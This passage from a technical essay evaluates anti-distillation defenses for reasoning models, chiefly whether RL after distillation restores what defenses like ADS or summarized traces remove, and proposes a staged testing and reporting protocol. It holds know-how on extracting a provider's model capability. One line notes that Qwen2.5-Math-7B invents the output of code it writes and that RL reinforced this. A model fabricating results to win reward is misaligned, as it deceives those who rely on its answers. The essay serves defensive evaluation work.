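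The table gives each student's average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, the version of the MATH test mentioned earlier. The teachers had no defense, and each student trained on the same questions in distillation and in RL. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run RL after distillation on students with more than 3 billion parameters. The last two columns show what the teacher adds for an attacker who doesn't use RL and for one who does.

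| Student | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL | Distillation gain without RL | Distillation gain with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 26.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 17.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
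| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – | 20.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – | 19.5 | – |

RL alone beat distillation alone for seven of the eight students. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tends to write Python code and then make up the code's output. This often gave the right answer, so RL reinforced the behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code.

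Distillation followed by RL gave the highest average for each of the five students that had both. An attacker who can do both therefore has good reason to, so the relevant test of a defense is the student's score after both stages.

The last two columns matter even more for testing defenses. Without RL, Qwen2.5-1.5B gains nearly 27 points from the teacher, so a defense has a large gain to reduce. With RL, an attacker can reach 64.6% without any teacher text, and distilling first adds only half a point. For Gemma 2B, the teacher's text raises the score more with RL than without it. The score immediately after distillation is therefore a poor guide to how much the text ultimately helps an attacker, and can lead to an overestimate or an underestimate.

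### What distillation leaves for RL to build on

Distillation can help RL even when it improves accuracy less than RL does. To show why, Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that a model answers a question correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows roughly which questions a model can solve at all. Consider two invented models:

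| Model | Chance of success on easy half | Chance of success on hard half | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 36% | 96% |

Model A is more accurate, but RL can't improve it on the hard questions because Model A never gets one right. Model B answers a hard question correctly once in 50 attempts, so a group of 8 attempts contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time, which gives RL something to reinforce.

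Distilled students in the experiments resembled model B. RL raised accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Javaheri and colleagues estimated these values from 256 answers to each question, with k up to 128.

They also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the two directions in which one can measure KL divergence. Training on randomly sampled teacher responses is, on average, the same as minimizing

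KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(y) log[p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)].

This sum is large when the teacher often produces a response to which the student assigns almost no probability. The student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher does, including methods the student rarely used before, and some of that probability ends up on wrong answers.

RL with a bonus for varied output maximizes E[r] + βH, where r is the checker's score, H is the entropy of the student's output (a measure of its variety) and β is the size of the bonus. Now define an ideal teacher that writes response y with probability exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the divergence in the other direction gives

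KL(student ‖ ideal) = −E[r]/β − H + log Z.

Since Z doesn't depend on the student, minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing E[r] + βH. The average is now over responses the student writes, so RL penalizes wrong answers but does little to teach the student correct methods it never uses. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative, but it fits the pattern that distillation adds new methods and RL makes the student use them reliably.

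This suggests that two defenses can produce the same score after distillation but do very different amounts of lasting harm. RL can probably restore the student's accuracy if it writes more junk but still sometimes finds the right method, whereas a student that never learned the method gives RL few correct solutions to reinforce. Measuring pass@k before RL could help an evaluator tell these cases apart, and it takes much less compute than a full RL run. Javaheri and colleagues do not report pass@k for students trained on defended text.

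### ADS followed by RL

Javaheri and colleagues tested ADS on two students. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B after RL. For Llama-3.2-3B, they used a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-7B after RL, and harder questions. The low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 10%, about 30% and 86% of its original value. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% loss too much for most providers to accept.

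| Teacher text | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL (%) | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL (%) | Llama-3.2-3B before RL (%) | Llama-3.2-3B after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, high | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Before RL, ADS seemed to protect the teacher from the Qwen student, by 3.1 points at the low setting and 7.3 at the mild one. After RL, both defended students scored slightly higher than the undefended one. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that RL broke the defense at these settings.

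But the student trained only with RL scored 40.3%, so distilling from undefended text added just 0.3 points, which left almost nothing for ADS to protect. The experiment shows that low and mild ADS text did this student no lasting harm, so an attacker who distills first and then runs RL needn't worry much about having trained on bad traces. It doesn't, however, show that the attacker gained anything valuable from them.

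The Minerva results support the paper's conclusion slightly better than the averages do. On Minerva, the student distilled from undefended text scored 39.4% after RL, compared with 36.9% for RL alone, and the students distilled from defended text kept nearly all of this gain, scoring 39.3% and 39.2%. On GSM8K, however, the student distilled from undefended text scored 45.6% after RL, below the 48.5% for RL alone.

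A gain of 2.5 points on one benchmark is also not much larger than the apparent variation between runs. In the main comparison of distillation and RL, Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with the undefended recipe averaged 35.8% before RL and 41.6% after it. In the ADS experiment, nominally the same recipe gave averages of 38.0% and 40.6%. The two averages after RL differ by 1 point, which is more than any of the differences between the undefended, low and mild students.

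Qwen2.5 was an unfortunate choice for this test. When Javaheri and colleagues ran their later experiments on summaries with Qwen2.5 models, they got the same results after RL whether the student had learned from full traces, reconstructed traces or nothing. They suggest the cause may be the models' known ability to improve under RL even when the rewards have little to do with correctness.

### The replication with Llama

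Llama-3.2-3B is a better student for testing the defense because it had more to gain from the teacher. The result was also quite different. After RL, the student trained on undefended text scored 27.9%, while the two trained on ADS text scored 22.3% and 21.4%.

RL widened the gap between the undefended and defended students from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the low setting and from 4.5 to 6.5 points at the mild setting. An evaluator who stopped after distillation would have concluded that the low setting gave almost no protection. Much of the final difference comes from GSM8K, where the undefended student scored 45.7% and the defended students scored 36.9% and 32.5%, but the defended students also scored lower on both harder benchmarks.

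The defended students finished below the 24.3% reported for RL alone. If that baseline is right, this attacker should discard the text. But the three benchmark scores behind it are identical to those in the earlier comparison, which used easier training questions, so it seems that nobody ran RL alone on the harder ones. The true baseline could be higher or lower, which makes the distillation gain uncertain for both the undefended and defended text. The protection figures don't have this problem because they compare students trained on the same questions.

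Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the gap may have persisted only because the defended students had a worse teacher. This is plausible, since ADS made many of the teacher's answers wrong, and a student might have done just as badly with any teacher of that accuracy. If so, the proxy student's gradients added nothing, and the provider could have had the same protection by raising the sampling temperature, without running a proxy.

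A worse teacher still protects the provider, though, because the attacker ends up with a weaker model whatever the reason. The explanation does affect whether ADS is worth the computation it requires, but Javaheri and colleagues have not tested it. They could do so by adding RL to the two controls from Savani and colleagues, temperature sampling and shuffled ADS scores, with the teacher equally accurate in each case. If the ADS student still did worse than the control students, the teacher's lower accuracy could not fully explain its deficit.

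The replication also included two weaker settings, λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.02. Immediately after distillation, students trained on this text averaged 18.4% and 18.7%, against 18.5% for undefended text, so ADS appeared to have no effect. Javaheri and colleagues did not report RL results for these students. Since the gap at the low setting quadrupled during RL, the weaker settings are worth testing after RL too. A defense that barely degrades the teacher's performance and harms students only after RL would interest a provider much more than any setting in the table.

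The results for the two students support the recommendation to test after RL, because RL changed the measured protection in both cases. They don't support a general claim that RL defeats ADS. The defense disappeared for the student that had almost nothing to gain from the teacher, but became stronger for the student that did have something to gain. Because there was only one student of each kind, and the two had different teachers and questions, we can't tell whether the model family, its starting ability or the training data caused the difference.

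### Expanding summaries into full traces

The more convincing evidence that RL can weaken a defense comes from work on the reasoning summaries that commercial providers release. Javaheri and colleagues first studied such summaries using open models, so that they could compare them with the original traces. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B trained with RL, and another model summarized its reasoning. A weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then expanded the summaries into full solutions. The student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B.

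| Training | GSM8K (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, before RL | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries, before RL | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, after RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, after RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Before RL, the student trained on expanded summaries scored below the full-trace student on all three benchmarks, so summarizing looked like a moderately successful defense. After RL, the summary-trained student nearly matched the full-trace student on Minerva and scored slightly higher on MATH-500. It also beat RL alone by 5 to 6 points on both, so in this case the attacker gained from using the teacher.

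On GSM8K, however, the student trained on expanded summaries finished 12 points behind the full-trace student and 4 points behind the one that used only RL. Javaheri and colleagues left GSM8K out of their main comparison because real attackers are probably interested in harder problems, but an attacker who wanted a generally capable model would still notice the loss.

A further round of distillation and RL on harder questions closed the gap on GSM8K, where the student trained on expanded summaries scored 49.0% and the student trained on full traces scored 48.4%. But the full-trace student pulled ahead by about 2 points on each of the harder benchmarks. No student received two rounds of RL without teacher text, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the teacher.

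To check whether the benefit came from the expander itself, Javaheri and colleagues had the expander solve the problems without the summaries, trained a student on its solutions, and then trained that student further with RL. On the harder problems, this student did no better than one trained with RL alone, so the useful information must have come from the teacher's summaries.

They also trained a student directly on the unexpanded summaries. It improved after distillation, but the benefit disappeared after RL, so testing the student only before RL would have been misleading. Only the expanded summaries led to a lasting improvement. A possible reason is that a summary describes what each step achieves without showing how to carry it out, so a student that learns to write this way has no full derivations for RL to reinforce.

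Javaheri and colleagues also found that, on the harder problems after RL, text expanded from commercial models' summaries helped the student about as much as full reasoning did.

The open-model summaries were quite informative. One published example lists every step of the solution to a polynomial problem in order, with the main intermediate results, and omits mostly the algebra between them. A model needs much less skill to fill in that algebra than to solve the problem. A shorter summary without the intermediate results might have helped the student much less, but it would also have given customers less to check. The results therefore apply to summaries with roughly this much detail, and an evaluator should test the summaries that a provider releases.

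### Larger students and other subjects

The summary result depends on a single student model. Qwen2.5 students showed no difference after RL, and Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B did too poorly before RL to be usable. The researchers suspect that a student needs a certain minimum ability to benefit from expanded summaries. If so, larger students might benefit more, but no RL experiment on defended or summarized text has used a student with more than 3 billion parameters.

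A comparison of existing models suggests that RL remains useful at a larger scale. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RL averaged 93.6% on the same three benchmarks, while a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4%. Different teams trained these models on different data, so the comparison provides little evidence about the methods themselves. Neither model was trained on defended text.

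All the RL experiments also used math problems, where a program can check the answer. Programming tasks with automatic tests should be similar, and Javaheri and colleagues expect their findings to extend to long coding tasks. For open-ended writing or advice, an attacker would have to use another model as a judge instead. RL might then reinforce whatever the judge scores highly, including odd habits that the student picked up from defended text. In those areas, the score immediately after distillation may be closer to the student's final performance, though nobody has tested this.

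Few researchers have included RL in their tests so far. Ngo and Chattopadhyay, whose paper appeared two months after the RL experiments, used only paraphrasing and rewriting as adaptive attacks. The traces altered by their defense usually still contain a correct solution, so a student trained on them should often find one within a few attempts. RL would reinforce those correct attempts and probably remove much of the loss that Ngo and Chattopadhyay measured. TARS deletes the sentences that set out a plan, which could leave the student with fewer correct attempts to reinforce, so its effect might last longer.

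## Running the whole test and reporting it

An attacker makes all of these choices together, and one choice can change how much another helps. Cleaning the text may help one student but not another, and a treatment that looks useless after fine-tuning may help after RL. A full test therefore has to cover combinations of choices while remaining practical to run. The evaluator should also settle each open question before seeing which answer would make the defense look better. The following order meets these requirements.

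1. Write down the claim and the attacker it covers. The claim needs a number, such as "the attacker gains at most 5 points from the defended text". The attacker needs a query budget, a supply of prompts, an interface, a largest student size and a limit on computing power. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that the attacker should know how the defense works, apart from secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker can't extract. By that rule, Ngo and Chattopadhyay may keep secret the key that selects a style for each request, but not the four styles.
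2. Fix the defense and its strengths. On separate prompts, find the strongest setting the provider would accept, then add one or two milder settings and the undefended teacher. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that someone constructs after the designers have completely specified the defense. If the designers change it in response to a result, the search has to start again.
3. Choose recipes on every axis, starting with the simple one. Include at least one student family, one treatment of the text and one training method that the designers did not use while building the defense.
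4. Tune every student on undefended and defended text alike, with the same list of settings and the same validation questions.
5. Measure N, U and D, the scores without teacher text, with undefended text and with defended text. N should include everything else the recipe uses, such as RL or a rewriting model.
6. Search for the strongest recipe by combining the choices that helped.
7. Run the strongest recipe and the simple one again with fresh seeds, and score them on test questions that played no part in the search. The new seeds should cover the teacher's sampling as well as the student's training.
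8. Report every run, including the recipes that failed, and release the code, the students and the defended text.

Step 3 works best if somebody other than the designers does it. Tramèr and colleagues looked through each defense paper and its source code for reasons the defense might fail, and then built attacks around those reasons. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers' and outsiders' results can differ in a related field, which tries to make the safeguards of downloadable models survive fine-tuning. Papers in that field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses last several hundred. The recipes also need to differ substantially, because three programs that delete repetition in slightly different ways count as roughly one treatment.

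Some controls can show whether the test itself works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) borrows two from earlier work on measuring changes in model output: a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and a positive control, which uses a case with a known effect. In a distillation test, the null test would train students on two separate draws of undefended text, and the measured protection should be close to zero. For a positive control, the evaluator could insert loops into good traces and run the cleaning program on them. If the student's score doesn't recover, the program is faulty, and its failure against a real defense means little.

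### What three earlier proposals cover

Three papers from 2026 make proposals about how to test these defenses, and each leaves out things that the others include:

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* | Results at several query budgets, data budgets and interfaces | Choice of student, RL, trace quality, the provider's running costs |
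| *The Distillation Game* | Score of a reweighting student, judged together with generation cost and trace quality | Extra queries, rewriting, RL, choice of student |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Student's score after RL | Query budget, trace quality, the provider's running costs |

The framework in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* is the most general. It can also describe account limits, which reduce the query budget, and watermarks, which the attacker has to avoid or remove. But two attackers with the same budgets and interface could train very different students, so the budgets and interface don't determine the result. Of the three papers, only *The Distillation Game* has criteria that would have caught the two-word "reasoning traces" in the rewritten GSM8K file. Javaheri and colleagues cover the training stage, which the other two omit, but they trained on ADS text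 without cleaning it.

The main disagreement is over how to count the cost of the attacker's own computing. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* counts all local work as free, while Javaheri and colleagues call RL the most compute-intensive part of training after pretraining. A provider can't prevent local work, so a test shouldn't exclude it, but the attacker still has to pay for it. *The Distillation Game* doesn't price computing, and its limit on reweighting doesn't correspond to a real attacker's budget.

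An evaluator can avoid deciding whether to limit the attacker's compute by recording the GPU-hours each recipe used and reporting the best score within each of several limits. Suppose an attacker who can only fine-tune reaches 45 with defended text and 38 without it, while one who can also use RL reaches 56 and 48. The defended text adds 7 points for the first attacker and 8 for the second, so the conclusion hardly depends on whether compute is limited.

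The papers also disagree about which settings a provider could use. A teacher that starts at 90% accuracy and loses a tenth of it falls to 81%. Javaheri and colleagues consider that loss too large, whereas *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* treats everything down to 70% as usable. A successful attack on a teacher at 75% is therefore relevant only under the second standard.

Finally, *The Distillation Game* is right that its results are lower bounds on what a better attacker could learn, but two lower bounds don't show which of two defenses is better. A defense that leaks slightly less to a student that reweights the text could leak more to a student that rewrites it or then trains with RL. To rank defenses, the evaluator has to run the same search against each one, and that search has to be broad enough to find a strong recipe for each.

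### What the test costs

A moderate design might have four students, three treatments of the text (none, cleaning and rewriting) and two training methods (fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning followed by RL). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 recipes. With four defense strengths, counting the undefended teacher as one, and three seeds, the evaluator needs 24 × 4 × 3 = 288 runs. Measuring N for each student and training method adds 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs.

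Jiang's whole comparison had ten runs, each of which took 15 GPU-hours. At that rate, 288 runs would need 4,320 GPU-hours, or about six months on one GPU, and RL runs would take longer. The evaluator can save some of this time by starting each RL run from a student already fine-tuned in another run.

A staged design saves much more:

| Stage | Recipes | Strengths | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
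| Screen single choices | 9 | None and strongest | 1 | 18 |
| Combine the best choices | Up to 8 | None and strongest | 1 | Up to 16 |
| Confirm the simple recipe and the best on defended text | 2 | All 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Confirm the best on undefended text | 1 | None | 3 | 3 |
| Screen without teacher text | 8 | n/a | 1 | 8 |
| Confirm the best without teacher text | 1 | n/a | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | Up to 72 |

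The first stage tries one student with every combination of the three treatments and two training methods, six recipes in all, and tries the other three students only with fine-tuning on untreated text. It tests each treatment with and without RL because a treatment that looks poor before RL can catch up afterwards, as expanded summaries did on harder problems. The second stage tries every combination of the best two students and the best two treatments with both training methods.

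The total is less than a quarter of the 312 runs in the full design. If the evaluator also tunes the learning rate, using a single seed to try three values instead of one for each recipe and strength, the full design grows to 520 runs and the staged design to at most 164.

The staged design can miss the best recipe because it leaves at least 7 of the 24 untried. It is most likely to miss a student that does badly after fine-tuning but responds well to RL. In the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored far below Qwen2.5-1.5B after distillation but matched it with RL alone. A screen that used only fine-tuning would have dropped the Llama model. The design can also miss a treatment that helps only a student it has already dropped. And because it searches only at the strongest setting, it may choose heavy cleaning that throws away good text at a mild setting.

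One check that takes little compute is to pick six of the untried recipes at random and run each once at the strongest setting. If any of them clearly beats the chosen recipe, the search was too narrow.

An evaluator with more computing power could automate the search. Hossain and colleagues gave an optimizer 40 trials for each pair of attack and model. They kept the setting that weakened the safeguards most while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could pick models that complied with harmful requests but were too weak to help much. A search for the best GSM8K student needs a similar limit if the attacker wants a generally capable model, because the student with the highest GSM8K score may have lost other abilities.

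### How large a difference has to be

A score near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,319), or about 1.4 points. On 500 questions it is about 2.2 points. If two students answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.9 points with 1,319 questions each, or 3.2 points with 500 each.

Students normally answer the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference in score on each question and reporting the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose only student A answers 152 of the GSM8K questions correctly, only student B answers another 112 correctly, and the two are both right or both wrong on the remaining 1,055. Student A leads by 40 questions, or 3.0 points. The standard error is √(264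 − 40²/1,319) / 1,319, or about 1.2 points, so the lead is 2.5 standard errors. If the evaluator had treated the two sets of scores as independent, the lead would have been only 1.6 standard errors, and they might have dismissed a real difference.

Part of a score's error comes from which questions are on the test, and part from randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. Sampling more answers to each question reduces only the second kind of error, so it can't make up for a short test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was greatest on two competition exams with 30 and 40 questions. One of them is AIME 2024, where the PART defense caused a drop equivalent to about two questions.

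Retraining the student adds another source of error that the usual error bars leave out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA training recipe, changing only the seed, which sets the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the data. Scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the usual sampling error. If that ratio held on GSM8K, one run would have a training error of about 2.8 points. Averaging three seeds would reduce this to 1.6 points but would not reduce the 1.4 points of error from the choice of questions. The total error would be about 2.1 points.

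Scores vary more between training runs in some experiments than in others. In *The Distillation Game*, standard errors over three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points, which implies standard deviations between runs of about 0.3 to 5 points. RL recipes may need more seeds than fine-tuning. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three models with five seeds each, and the one trained by fine-tuning was slightly more stable than the two trained with RL.

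These errors can easily produce a difference that researchers then try to explain. Jiang noticed that some students trained on defended text beat the undefended student at programming. Chance is enough to explain this, because the largest lead was 4 problems out of 164, or 2.4 points, and one such score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Jiang suggested instead that altering the text had kept the student from fitting its training data too closely.

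Reporting the highest score from a search over many recipes also exaggerates the attacker's success. If all 24 recipes are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. With an error of 3 points, it will be nearly 6 points too high. Similarly, designers make a defense look stronger than it is when they try many variants and publish the one with the lowest student score. In both cases, the evaluator can correct this by running the winner again with fresh seeds and reporting only the new scores. The evaluator may still have picked the wrong recipe, so the fresh score is a lower bound on the best available recipe's score.

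The evaluator should average each student's score over the questions and then take the highest average, because an attacker who distills a model has to settle on one student. Taking the best answer to each question from 24 students would make a set of mediocre students look nearly perfect. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the most successful attack on each image separately, since an attacker can choose a different attack for every image.

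### A model results table

The scores in this example are invented. The claim is that the attacker gains at most 10 points at the defense's strongest usable setting. The attacker may send 10,000 queries, receives text only, and can train a student of up to 8 billion parameters with up to 500 GPU-hours. The strongest recipe on defended text uses an 8-billion-parameter student, cleans the text, and includes RL. The strongest recipe on undefended text is the same but without the cleaning. Without teacher text, the best student reaches 48%.

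| Strength | Teacher (%) | Trace quality (1–5) | Generation time | Student, simple recipe (%) | Student, strongest recipe (%) | Distillation gain | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 4.4 | 1.0× | 58 | 64 | 16 | n/a |
| Mild | 89.5 | 4.3 | 1.6× | 50 | 63 | 15 | 1 |
| Medium | 88.6 | 4.1 | 1.6× | 41 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| Strong | 87.2 | 3.8 | 1.6× | 33 | 56 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns use the strongest recipe. Each student's score is an average over three fresh seeds, with a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points if their errors are independent.

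With only the simple recipe, the strong setting looks like a complete success, because the student ends up 15 points below what the attacker could reach without the teacher. With the strongest recipe, the strong setting still removes about half of the attacker's gain, a protection of 8 points that is nearly three times its standard error. At the mild setting, the measured protection is 1 point, and the true value could easily be zero.

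The measured gain of 8 points is below the 10 in the claim, but it doesn't support the claim because the 95% upper limit, found by adding 1.645 standard errors, is 12.6 points. Getting that limit down to 10 would take a standard error of about 1.2 points, which means more seeds and probably more test questions. It also helps to fix the margin before seeing any results, a rule that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* keeps from the earlier method. The same reasoning applies to a claim that the attacker gains nothing, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may just mean that the test was too small.

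The average over all recipes is also worth reporting. Hossain and colleagues report an average over attacks alongside the worst case because it suggests how much searching an attacker might need to do. A defense that fails against one of 24 recipes is better than one that fails against 20 of them, even if their worst scores are equal.

### Warning signs in a published test

Most of these apply to papers that propose a defense, and the last two to papers that claim to break one.

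- The paper gives no score for a student without teacher text, so a reader can't tell whether the student had anything to gain.
- The paper reports only whether the teacher's answers are correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for a teacher that keeps its answers right while its reasoning deteriorates. A few complete traces, chosen at random, and their median length would reveal the worst cases.
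- Every student has the same learning rate and number of passes, and the researchers chose both on undefended text.
- An elaborate attack does worse than the simple recipe, and the paper presents this as evidence of robustness without looking for a mistake in the attack.
- The student scores below the level of random guessing, and the paper doesn't count invalid answers separately.
- The student's score doesn't fall as the defense gets stronger. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends similar checks for image classifiers, including extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. For distillation, the corresponding curve should start at a strength of zero, where the defended student ought to match the undefended one.
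- The only students come from the family of the proxy, or the only adaptive attacks are ones that the designers had in mind when they built the defense.
- The main result depends on a difference of 2 or 3 points between single training runs.
- The attack succeeds only at a strength that would ruin the teacher for customers.
- The attack uses another model to rewrite the text, but the paper doesn't test how well a student does when that model solves the problems by itself.

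A paper with several of these problems may still describe a good defense, but a provider shouldn't rely on that defense until somebody has repeated the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that a useless defense could satisfy every item on its own checklist, and that some of the strongest defenses of the time didn't satisfy them all.

### What a finite search can establish

Even after the whole protocol has been run, an attacker is free to use a recipe outside the 24 tested, and more computing doesn't fix this. Suppose an evaluator draws 24 recipes at random from a large set and none of them reaches a score of 60. At 95% confidence, up to about 12% of the recipes in the set could still reach it, and an attacker picking at random would then need eight or nine tries on average. Well-chosen recipes are stronger evidence than random ones, but nobody can say by how much.

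A proof would be better, but it is hard to see what form it could take. Even for image classifiers, proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples and changes below a fixed size. A proof about distillation would have to cover every student and every way of training it. Removing information comes closest to a guarantee, but it doesn't cap the student's score, because the attacker can sometimes work out the missing steps.

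A claim limited to stated recipes and budgets is still useful because providers mostly need to know which of two defenses leaks less under the same search, and whether breaking one takes ten GPU-hours or ten thousand. They rarely need to know whether a defense is unbreakable. The claim should include the date and the interface, since a new input channel or training method can make it obsolete. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* warns that deploying a defense whose coverage is overstated could do more harm than having none, because providers and regulators may rely on it and neglect better protection.

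Bounded claims like those in the results table can help a provider choose between defenses. The strong setting halves the gain of the strongest attacker that the evaluator could build, but it lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, makes the traces less clear and increases generation time by 60%. The provider could instead spend the same money on detecting distillation across groups of related queries, which Javaheri and colleagues consider more promising than altering individual responses. If it had only the simple recipe's score of 33%, it would probably conclude that it didn't need such detection.
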